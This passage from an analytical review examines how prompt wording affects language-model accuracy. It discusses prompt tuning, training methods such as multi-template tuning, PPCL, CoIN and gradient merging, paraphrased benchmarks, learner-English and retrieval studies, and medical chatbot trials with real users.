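| GPT-OSS-20B, is the response correct? | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% | 12.7% → 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, type of multiple sclerosis | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% | 76.0% → 75.8% |
| Average of all nine combinations | 71.7% → 68.0% | 20.8% → 13.4% | 50.9% → 54.6% |

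The flip rate fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and accuracy fell in seven. On average, the floor rose by about as much as accuracy fell. A model can have a low flip rate without being accurate, since one that always replied "yes" would have a flip rate of zero. Llama-4 Maverick (first row) became very stable, but its accuracy on a yes-or-no question was 52.7%, so it may have been giving nearly everyone the same answer.

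Kolbeinsson and colleagues used only 50 examples and three paraphrases, and they seem to have scored the final prompts on the same 50 examples that guided the search, so the gains on new cases could be smaller. Measuring the flip rate takes no labels, but measuring accuracy does, and without the accuracy term the search could choose a prompt that produces consistent but wrong answers. The search also produces a template for a fixed task, which protects against edits to the developer's instruction but not against variation in how users word their requests.

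### What a person with one question can use

| Method | Labelled examples | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by the same model | None | One short call |
| Trained rewriter | None for the user | One short call |
| Averaging next-token probabilities | None | Ten paraphrases, and eleven calculations per token |
| Voting on finished answers | None, with a standard number of votes | One call for paraphrases, then two to six answers |
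| Chain-of-thought prompting | None | A longer answer |
| Worked examples | A few | A longer prompt |
| Prompt tuned for stability | Dozens | None after tuning |

A user can ask the model for reasoning, or can vote by hand by phrasing a question in several ways and keeping the most common answer. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend four paraphrases as a starting point. For a request without a fixed answer, the user has to read the responses and choose one, which works only if they can recognise a good response.

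## Raising worst-case scores through training

Training changes the model's weights, so the developer does the extra computation once instead of on every call. The simplest method is to train the model on many wordings of each task. More elaborate methods add a second term to the loss, the quantity that training lowers, which penalises the model for treating equivalent wordings differently.

### Training on many templates

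Fine-tuning pairs prompts x with desired answers y and adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy,

L_CE = −average over the tokens of y of log P(token | x, earlier tokens of y).

Standard instruction tuning puts each dataset into one template. Multi-template tuning keeps the same loss but shows every example in several templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried three ways of filling batches, the groups of examples behind each update of the weights:

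- Shuffled: examples and templates mix at random.
- One template per batch: all the examples in a batch share a template, and the same examples return later in another.
- All templates in one batch: each batch contains every wording of a few examples.

More templates generally help, but Sadrieh found that most of the gain comes from the first few. Choosing one good template was no substitute for using several. Two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

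Fine-tuning on one template may be enough to raise worst-case scores on a narrow skill. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on the question as unclear. But *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on a single template to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, then tested them on four versions of the prompt, including one phrased as a question and one with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Every model did better on its worst version after fine-tuning than on its best version before.

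### PPCL and CoIN

PPCL, which Yao Qiang and colleagues published in 2024, penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between two wordings:

L = λ₁ L_CE(original) + λ₂ L_CE(paraphrase) + λ₃ JS(p ‖ q).

Here p and q are the model's token probabilities under the two wordings, averaged over the answer, and the λs are weights. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q are from their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

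JS(p ‖ q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording of the spam question and 0.4 under the other. The midpoint is 0.65 and the divergence is 0.15. The divergence would be zero if both probabilities were 0.65, but also if both were 0.1, so only the cross-entropy terms favour the correct answer.

CoIN, by Tianyi Yan and colleagues (2024), works on hidden states. It takes the state h for one example in one template, the state h⁺ for the same example in another template, and two states h⁻ for a different example, one of them in the first template. The added loss is

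L_CoIN = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Models tend to group prompts by shared words, so the different example in the same template may look closer than the same example reworded. If the similarity is 0.6 for the reworded example and 0.8 and 0.5 for the different one, the loss is 4.0. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 cuts it to 0.13.

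### Swarm distillation

Both of those methods need correct answers. Swarm distillation, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the model's own. Cao and colleagues took 10,000 training prompts, paraphrased them, and picked two phrasings xᵢ and xⱼ of the same request. They trained the model to answer xⱼ as it had answered xᵢ, which amounts to lowering

−log P(yᵢ | xⱼ), where yᵢ is the model's answer to xᵢ.

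To decide when to stop training, they measured how much the log probability of each answer varied between phrasings of the prompt. This variation fell and then rose, so they kept the model from the point where it was lowest. The table shows win rates on RobustAlpacaEval before and after training.

| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 → 3.89 | 19.52 → 19.31 | 43.54 → 40.27 | 13.32 → 12.72 |
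| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 → 5.99 | 23.97 → 22.09 | 52.05 → 47.78 | 16.25 → 14.30 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 → 7.99 | 29.18 → 26.44 | 54.86 → 50.15 | 15.61 → 14.83 |

The scores became slightly steadier, but mostly because the best ones fell. Only the 13B model's worst score improved, and with about 100 cases, the gain of about one point could easily be chance. The 70B model's average fell proportionally more than its standard deviation. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their own answers, which may be worse than the original training data. The loss does not favour the better of two answers, so a bad answer to xᵢ becomes the target for xⱼ.

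### A controlled comparison

Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four base models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from types of tasks not used in training. The training tasks included question answering, summarization and sentiment, and the test tasks included inference, pronoun reference and commonsense reasoning. They updated all the weights of the two small models but trained the 8B models with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves most of the original ones unchanged.

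The table shows the Rouge-L score of the worst template. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the average gap between the best and worst templates divided by the average score over all four models.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Gap as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.210 | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.519 | 56% |
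| Many templates, shuffled | 0.310 | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.458 | 45% |
| One template per batch | 0.363 | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.493 | 42% |
| All templates in one batch | 0.379 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 40% |
| PPCL | 0.316 | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.470 | 47% |
| CoIN | 0.302 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.530 | 43% |

Training with one template per batch raised the worst-template score on Llama3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363. Some of the gain came from longer training, since each example appears several times. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on a single template for five passes instead of one, the score rose to 0.242, about a fifth of the gain. On Qwen3-0.6B, the extra passes accounted for about a third of the gain.

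On Llama3.1-8B, every method except CoIN lowered the worst-template score. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that this model had less room to improve because single-template training already worked well on it.

They report that a gap remained after every method, equal to 57% of average performance for single-template training and 40 to 47% for the others. These gaps are between templates. Sadrieh estimates that averaging by template removes 54% of the case-by-case gap, which implies that the gap within cases is roughly twice as large.

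Training helps less under a second scoring method, which doesn't have the model write an answer but picks the possible answer to which it assigns the highest probability. By this measure, using one template per batch raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8%, and shuffling lowered it. Much of the large Rouge-L gain may therefore come from learning the expected answer format, as it probably did with worked examples. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because a deployed model has to write its answer.

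The ranking of the multi-template methods is uncertain. The thesis recommends shuffling, while the later paper recommends either shuffling or one template per batch and finds the latter more reliable for worst-case scores. Training on all templates in one batch gave Llama3.2-1B a worst-template score of 0.289 in the thesis and 0.379 in the paper. The thesis used only templates that expect the same answer, which could explain the difference, but CoIN used such templates in both studies and its score still fell from 0.384 to 0.302. These shifts are as large as the whole range among the multi-template methods on that model. The significance tests resample test examples and not training runs, so they don't measure how much of the difference between methods would persist after retraining.

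### Why the added losses did little

CoIN did change the hidden states. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar the hidden states were for two wordings of one example than for two different examples. At the last token of the answer, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method. But in use, a model starts generating its answer from the end of the prompt. There, CoIN led by 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and trailed the best multi-template method on the Llama models.

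The way CoIN picks its examples may explain this. The reworded example has the same answer as the first one, but the different example does not. Because the model has already read the answer by the last token, it could lower the loss just by encoding that answer, without learning that two prompts mean the same thing.

Sadrieh tested a fix that applies the loss at the last token of the prompt. On the two small models, the similarity difference at that token rose to 0.61, from 0.21 and 0.08. The average score hardly changed on Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Methods that group prompts by meaning tend to score higher, but forcing a model to group them did not raise its score.

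PPCL also lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence between templates, which it penalises, but only on familiar tasks. The table shows the average divergence for Llama3.2-1B at the first token of the answer.

| Training | New examples of the training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| Many templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

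Shuffling alone achieved most of the reduction on the training tasks, so the extra term could add little. On unseen tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence of any method on this model. The single-template model had the lowest divergence but also the lowest worst-template score, so a model's outputs can agree across wordings and still be poor.

These results don't rule out either family of methods, because Sadrieh and Štefánik tested only one method from each. They tuned PPCL's weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's weight from the original paper. CoIN also had the best average score on Qwen3-8B, and PPCL had the highest average accuracy and the highest worst-template accuracy on Llama3.1-8B when the model only had to rank the possible answers.

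### Conflicting gradients

A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss fastest. Sadrieh and Štefánik put the same examples into different templates and compared the resulting gradients. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% of the trainable weights in Llama3.1-8B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. The average cosine similarity between template gradients was about 0.54, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by 18 to 20%. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

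They conclude that all the templates of an example should not go into one batch, because the optimiser then has to reconcile competing updates.

The measurements are partly redundant. If five gradients of equal length have an average cosine of 0.54, their average must be shorter than each of them by 1 − √((1 + 4 × 0.54)/5), or about 20%. If their entries follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, at least two of the five will disagree in sign on 67% of the weights. The reported sign conflict is therefore roughly what the cosine similarity implies. Gradients from different examples in the same template would also conflict, so comparing with them would show how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

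Separating the templates into different batches also doesn't remove the conflict, because if one batch raises a weight and the next lowers it, the two changes still largely cancel. The scores don't clearly support the explanation either, since putting all templates in one batch gave the highest worst-template scores on both small models.

### Merging gradients

Sadrieh's thesis tries to resolve the conflict directly by changing how the template gradients are combined. Its method Prompt-TIES has three steps:

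1. Set the smallest 20% of the entries in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Suppose three templates have gradients of +3, +2 and −4 on one weight. The ordinary average is +0.33. Prompt-TIES selects the positive sign and averages only +3 and +2, which gives +2.5. Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of entries instead of the smallest and scales up the rest to compensate.

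Sadrieh measures the result with the variance of each example's score across templates, leaving out examples that the model fails under every template.

| Model and training | Variance per example | Average score | Worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, shuffled | 0.114 | 0.522 | 0.309 |
| Llama3.2-1B, Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.500 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, shuffled | 0.124 | 0.548 | 0.441 |
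| Qwen3-0.6B, Prompt-TIES | 0.056 | 0.541 | 0.440 |

The variance roughly halves, so the standard deviation falls by a quarter to a third. Worst-template scores barely change. On the two 8B models, the merging methods were not the steadiest. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, because its updates for different templates may not line up weight by weight. Merging also needs memory to store a separate gradient for each template.

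The thesis cites large studies of multi-task training in which ordinary training, once properly tuned, matched specialised gradient methods. Sadrieh therefore compares the merging methods with several strong baselines. The merging methods' learning rates were not tuned separately, so the comparison may understate their performance. However, the merged gradient in the example ignores the third template, so the loss under that template may rise.

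### Variance or the worst score

Sadrieh argues that per-example variance is a better training target than the worst template's score, because averaging a template's score over examples hides failures that depend on the example.

That is a good argument against template averages, but variance can also fall when a model gets worse. If a model solves an example under five of ten templates, the variance is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 whether the model improves to nine of ten or declines to one. Of the six COPA questions that Sadrieh examined, Prompt-TIES answered four the same way under every template, and one of those four answers was wrong.

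Variance across prompts can fall because a model has become consistently wrong, but worst-prompt performance can't improve that way. A developer who tracks variance should therefore also track worst-prompt performance, or at least the average. On Llama3.2-1B, Prompt-TIES lowered the average by about two points and Prompt-DARE by four.

### Reinforcement learning and the worst wording

The most direct way to improve the worst case would be to train on it, by lowering

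average over cases of ( max over phrasings p of L(p) ).

This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst of a set of conditions instead of the average one. Several recent methods are similar but vary something other than the wording. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) observe that small shifts in wording can cause large failures. Their method gives more weight to the difficult parts of the model's response, and it scored 4.4 points higher than the standard version on a maths test. *TPO* (2026) alters the prompts by shifting their embeddings instead of rewriting them. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) improves worst-case quality by assigning weights to existing system prompts, without training the model.

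Other researchers reward consistency directly with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers and rewards each one relative to the rest. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) applies it to reordered versions of a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward for agreement within the group raised consistency on one test from 80.6% to 83.1%. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards stable job and investment recommendations when the gender phrasing of a request changes, and leaves general paraphrasing to future work.

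Reinforcement learning can also make a model more sensitive to wording, because a reward measured on one wording does not train the model to handle others. In *PromptRL* (2026), an image generator trained this way scored 0.92 on the original prompts but 0.81 on paraphrases, while a pretrained generator without such training scored the same or better on the paraphrases.

Training on the worst paraphrase would also make defective paraphrases more harmful, because the model would learn from prompts that no longer match their answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) partly addresses this problem when training a paraphrase generator, by giving no reward for any paraphrase that a judge model finds to have changed the meaning. Training on the CVaR over phrasings would be gentler than training on the maximum loss.

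### Large models and long answers

The controlled comparison includes no models larger than 8 billion parameters. Most of its answers are labels or short phrases, and Sadrieh and Štefánik warn that sensitivity may differ in long answers. The comparison also covers only supervised fine-tuning, although developers usually follow that with reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or undo the effect. The swarm distillation experiment included a 70B model and open-ended requests, but the method lowered that model's average and worst scores.

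None of these studies examines how the developers of frontier models train for varied wording. Paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 in Brittlebench. Training on many phrasings could explain this, but so could the model's greater ability or its having seen the test questions during training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train two versions of a large model, one with varied wordings and one without, and test both on new open-ended requests, running each phrasing several times.

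## How ordinary users' phrasings fare

Researchers or language models wrote nearly all the wordings in the studies so far. Benchmark questions are tidier than most of what people type, and many have been public for years. If models do better on the published wording of a question than on other wordings, a benchmark score overstates how well they do for users, even when users make no typing mistakes.

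### Benchmark questions in other words

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, from the University of Udine, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, and the answer options stayed the same. The strongest model tested was Mistral Large, from late 2024.

The researchers built 1,000 versions of each test by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. They checked where each model's score on the original questions fell among its 1,000 scores on these versions. On MMLU, the original score was above the middle half for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

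If the original wording were no better than the paraphrases, it would score above the middle half of them for about a quarter of the models, or eight or nine. The five models for which it scores within the middle half may not be real exceptions. Six of the weakest models score almost the same on every test, between 22% and 27%, as a model that always picks the same option would. Rewording can't lower such a score, so these models probably account for most of the five.

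Models therefore do seem to score higher on the published wording than on paraphrases, but it's less clear by how much. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the 1,000 scores lie very close together and losing a fraction of a point is enough to count as a decline. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. The original scores average 59% if each benchmark counts equally and 55% if each question does. The typical loss is therefore between less than one point and about five points.

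The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is unsurprising because the models' average scores range from 24% to 87%, and a shift of a few points can't reorder models that are far apart. The high correlation is less reassuring for someone choosing between two models that score within a point of each other, since a shift that size could reorder them.

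### Why the original wording does better

One possible cause, the Udine researchers conjecture, is that the models saw the test questions during training and partly memorized the answers, so rewording would disrupt their recall. Their evidence is that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, but the correlation is only −0.33 across six benchmarks, and with so few points it would need to be beyond about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant. All six benchmarks had time to get into the training data, since even the newest, MMLU, dates from September 2020, before any of the 34 models.

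Another possible cause is that paraphrasing damaged the questions. The instructions for GPT-4o mini told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag shows a model an unfinished passage and asks it to choose the ending, so a paraphrase that finishes the passage spoils the question. The researchers take the equal scores on the first and last paraphrases as support for the paraphrases' validity, but two equally damaged sets would also score the same. They plan to check the paraphrases by hand.

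Rewording a question can also do milder damage by making it fit poorly with its answer options. Question writers usually write the options to follow from the original wording, and a reworded question may no longer lead into them.

Testing models on questions written after their training ended would help separate these causes. If a model still does better on the original wordings than on careful paraphrases, memorization can't be the reason.

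### Chat prompts in a learner's English

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took Chinese prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, covering five kinds of writing task such as drafting messages, editing text and writing fiction. They then used Qwen3-32B to translate the prompts into English at several levels of proficiency.

The levels follow a rubric for marking learners' essays, which gives 1 to 4 points each for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). The dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 prompts. One request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level and is in correct English at higher levels.

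Thirty-four open-weight models answered the same 5,000 prompts, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The judge received a good translation of the original request instead of the flawed prompt, so it scored each answer against what the user had meant.

Each extra point a prompt scored on one part of the rubric was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.21. The effect of any one part is small, but a weak writer is usually weak in several. If the effects of the four parts in the main analysis add up, a prompt at the top level on all four would get an answer 0.8 to 1.4 points better than one at the bottom level on all four.

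Zhou and colleagues conclude that a prompt's discourse and vocabulary affect the style of the answer more than surface mistakes do. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but when a prompt had weaker organisation and vocabulary, so did the answer. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is limited may therefore get an email with some of the same limits.

Content and mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation) had the largest effects on answer quality. The main analysis left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other scores. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, organisation had almost no effect, and better grammar went with slightly worse answers.

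The content effect is also ambiguous. The translator's instructions describe the lowest level of content as vague, off-topic or insufficient, so some prompts at that level may have lost details that the judge still expected the answer to cover. Human ratings of 100 translations showed no sign that low-content prompts lost more of the meaning, but the sample is small.

A chat log alone can't show how phrasing affects responses, because people who write differently also ask for different things. Translating one request at several levels of English proficiency keeps the request the same, but it replaces users' own English with a model's imitation of learners' English. The imitation covers only Chinese speakers and the first message of a conversation. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human raters. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

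### Queries that go through a search engine

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the best passages into the prompt before the model answers. Bad wording can then harm both the search and the answer.

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested two search models and nine language models of up to 72 billion parameters on altered questions. They took 5,000 questions from each of four datasets and had GPT-4o mini make them less formal, less readable or more polite. They also added typos and, separately, translated the questions into Afrikaans and back.

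The largest relative drop in search quality was 40%, for informal questions on MS MARCO, a set of real queries from the Bing search engine. The score for finding the answer in the top five passages started low, at 0.25, and fell to about 0.15. Across all the tests, the average drop was 16.7% for one search model and 13.3% for the other.

The drop in answer quality depends a good deal on how the responses are scored. The usual method checks whether the known answer appears word for word in the response, but the researchers also had a judge model mark the responses. The table shows the relative drops for Qwen2.5-72B under both methods, using the same search model.

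| Rewriting | PopQA, word match | PopQA, judge | MS MARCO, word match | MS MARCO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less readable | 16% | 19% | 8% | 11% |
| Less formal | 11% | 12% | 21% | 4% |
| More polite | 7% | 7% | 17% | 2% |
| Typos | 19% | 21% | 8% | 5% |
| Translated and back | 34% | 36% | 27% | 15% |

On PopQA, a set of short questions about named people and things, the word-for-word check and the judge agree. On MS MARCO, most of the harm from informal and polite wording disappears when the judge scores the answers. The model was probably giving much the same answer in different words, which the word-for-word check counts as a failure.

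Translation did the most damage under either method, partly because it lost information. In a question about who built HMS Blankney, for example, it changed the name to "HMS Blankey". Human annotators checked 250 rewritten questions and found that between 87% and 100% kept their meaning, depending on the kind of rewriting. But they allowed up to two changed letters in a name, and a misspelling alone can make a search fail. Such failures are realistic because users do misspell names, but they aren't caused by sensitivity to paraphrase.

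Search made the systems more sensitive to phrasing. On PopQA, rewriting the questions lowered scores by 22.5% on average with search and by 10.8% when the models answered from memory. The right passages were mostly still in the search results, but lower down. Typos reduced one search model's success at finding them by 22% within the top five passages and 12% within the top 100. Re-sorting the results with a second, slower model raised answer scores by 8.5% for rewritten questions and 1.8% for the originals, although the rewritten questions still scored lower.

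The original queries in MS MARCO and Natural Questions already came from real people typing into Bing and Google, such as "who stars in the new movie the post". The informal rewrites are chattier, such as "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?". For these two datasets, the experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when people write to a search system the way they write to a chatbot.

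### Medical questions in doctors' words

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models on reworded questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models mostly handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with a long-standing cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original and from a version with synonyms, but chose fluid on the lungs after the sentences were rearranged.

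The study provides little evidence about patients. The program replaced everyday terms with technical ones, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", while patients tend to do the opposite. Some replacements were also wrong, such as "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The models are several generations old, and the medical ones include BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which aren't chatbots.

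### Members of the public with a chatbot

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care the scenario called for, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

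The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the scenario and names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

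People using a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. All the groups chose the right care about equally often, which was less than half the time.

The average falls by about 26 points between the first and second rows and by at least 34 between the second and third, so more than half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a right answer. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. The participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39%, so participants were not good at picking out the right suggestions. Part of the fall may also come from the scoring, which accepts any one match and so favors a model that lists many conditions over participants, who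 listed 1.3 on average.

Users' messages could explain only the 26-point loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in very similar messages. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the messages were not paraphrases and the pair is not a clean example of sensitivity to wording. The model should still have taken the first message seriously,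 because the three shared symptoms are alarming enough together.

This design shows what people with a given problem get from a chatbot, which none of the rewriting studies can. It doesn't show how much of the loss is due to wording, because the participants' messages differed in both wording and content. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient knows more about their own pain than a participant can learn from a written scenario, but may be frightened or in a hurry. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models tested are now old. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether people would get better results from them.

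They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones. How well simulated patients did on a scenario did not predict how well real people named conditions on it, and only weakly predicted how well they chose care. The simulated patients' choices of care were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This is a reason for caution about every study that has a language model imitate users, because if the imitations are too alike, the measured gap between the best and worst wordings will be too small.

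### What better wording can't fix

A model that handles every paraphrase equally well can still fail a user who leaves something out. Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same sentence about a bad headache. Ninety need rest and ten need an ambulance, but the sentence omits the detail that separates them. Whichever the model recommends, it will be wrong for one group. If it were perfectly robust to paraphrase, it would make the same mistake however they phrased the sentence. To advise both groups correctly, it has to ask for the missing detail.

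*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out, omitting different ones from a set of 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The models could often guess a missing requirement, but not consistently, and their performance on unstated requirements was more likely to get worse when a developer updated the model. Telling users to "be more specific" is good advice only up to a point, because the models struggled to follow long, complex instructions and performed worse when one prompt included every requirement.

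Researchers could use the conversations that Bean and colleagues published to separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing information. They would need to run each participant's first message several times in each of three forms: as written, in polished English with no new facts, and in the participant's own style with the missing symptoms added. The gain from the second form would measure the effect of wording, and the gain from the third would measure the effect of missing information.

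An assistant can also collect the information itself. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two versions of an agent that guides people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's health, and about as safe as the chatbot's. Participants who used the agents were more likely to report feeling prepared.

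This is encouraging because the study used real users with their own appointments. But it measured ratings of the conversations and how people felt straight afterwards, not whether anyone made a better decision. The averages also don't show what happened to the users who explained themselves worst.

### Novices, experts and automatic prompt writers

If people write better prompts with practice, the worst wordings should come mostly from beginners. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested a tutoring program on 15 professional software developers. Before the training, their prompts scored 63 on average, and the scores had almost no correlation with years of programming experience (0.11). But with 15 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the study is too small to show whether experience matters.

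Thirteen of the 15 developers wrote higher-scoring prompts after the coaching. A language model scored the prompts with the same set-up that the tutor used to evaluate them, so the developers had learned to satisfy the scorer. The scores don't measure whether the new prompts produced better code.

Current frontier models aren't necessarily the best prompt writers either. *RLPE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model. Its prompts beat those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, and it improved existing prompts by three times as much as either of them. Its skill carried over only partly to a dataset it hadn't trained on, where automatic prompt optimisers and one of the frontier models did substantially better.

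Expert knowledge can beat automatic tuning when it adds information, such as worked examples, and not just better wording. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) compared prompts that had GPT-4o judge whether a research idea was new. A prompt with expert-labelled examples did better than those produced by two automatic optimisers, DSPy and TextGrad, and TextGrad failed to improve on its starting prompt. The researchers suspect that the optimisers had too few examples to learn from.

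These studies compare developers with themselves, models with models, and one expert prompt with two optimisers. They don't show how much worse a novice's prompt does than an expert's on a current model when both writers know the same facts about the problem. A fair test would give novices and experts the same cases, score the model's answers instead of the prompts, and include an automatic rewriter as a third group.

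### When the bad wordings belong to the same people

Worst-prompt performance treats each request separately, but someone who writes in a second language or in short, unpunctuated bursts does so for most of their requests. Their style works more like a template, so a measure that accounts for it would average each writer's scores over many requests and then look at the lowest averages.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests. If everyone faces the same risk, a person who asks 20 questions gets about two bad answers. If instead a fifth of users see a 30% failure rate and the rest see 5%, the overall rate is still 10%, but people in the first group get about six bad answers each and the others get about one. A guarantee about the overall rate wouldn't distinguish the two situations.

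The gap between writers is probably smaller than the gap within a single case, for the same reason that the gap between templates is. The small effect of each part of the FABLE rubric fits this. But a small disadvantage that always falls on the same people doesn't average out for them, and if it comes from how they write in general, they can't escape it through a lucky phrasing.

They may also be less able to recover from a bad answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that a user who gets a worse first answer needs extra messages and time to catch up, and they count this as a disadvantage in itself. The user must also notice that the answer is bad, which is hard for someone reading in a second language or asking about an unfamiliar subject. Even in their own language, participants in the medical experiment could rarely pick the right condition from the chatbot's suggestions.

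It is still unknown how consistently the same people get bad results from one request to the next. No real people wrote the English in the FABLE prompts, and the medical participants completed at most two scenarios each, too few to separate the effect of a person's style from bad luck. Measuring this would take a few hundred people, each writing their own prompts for the same few dozen cases, with several runs of every prompt.
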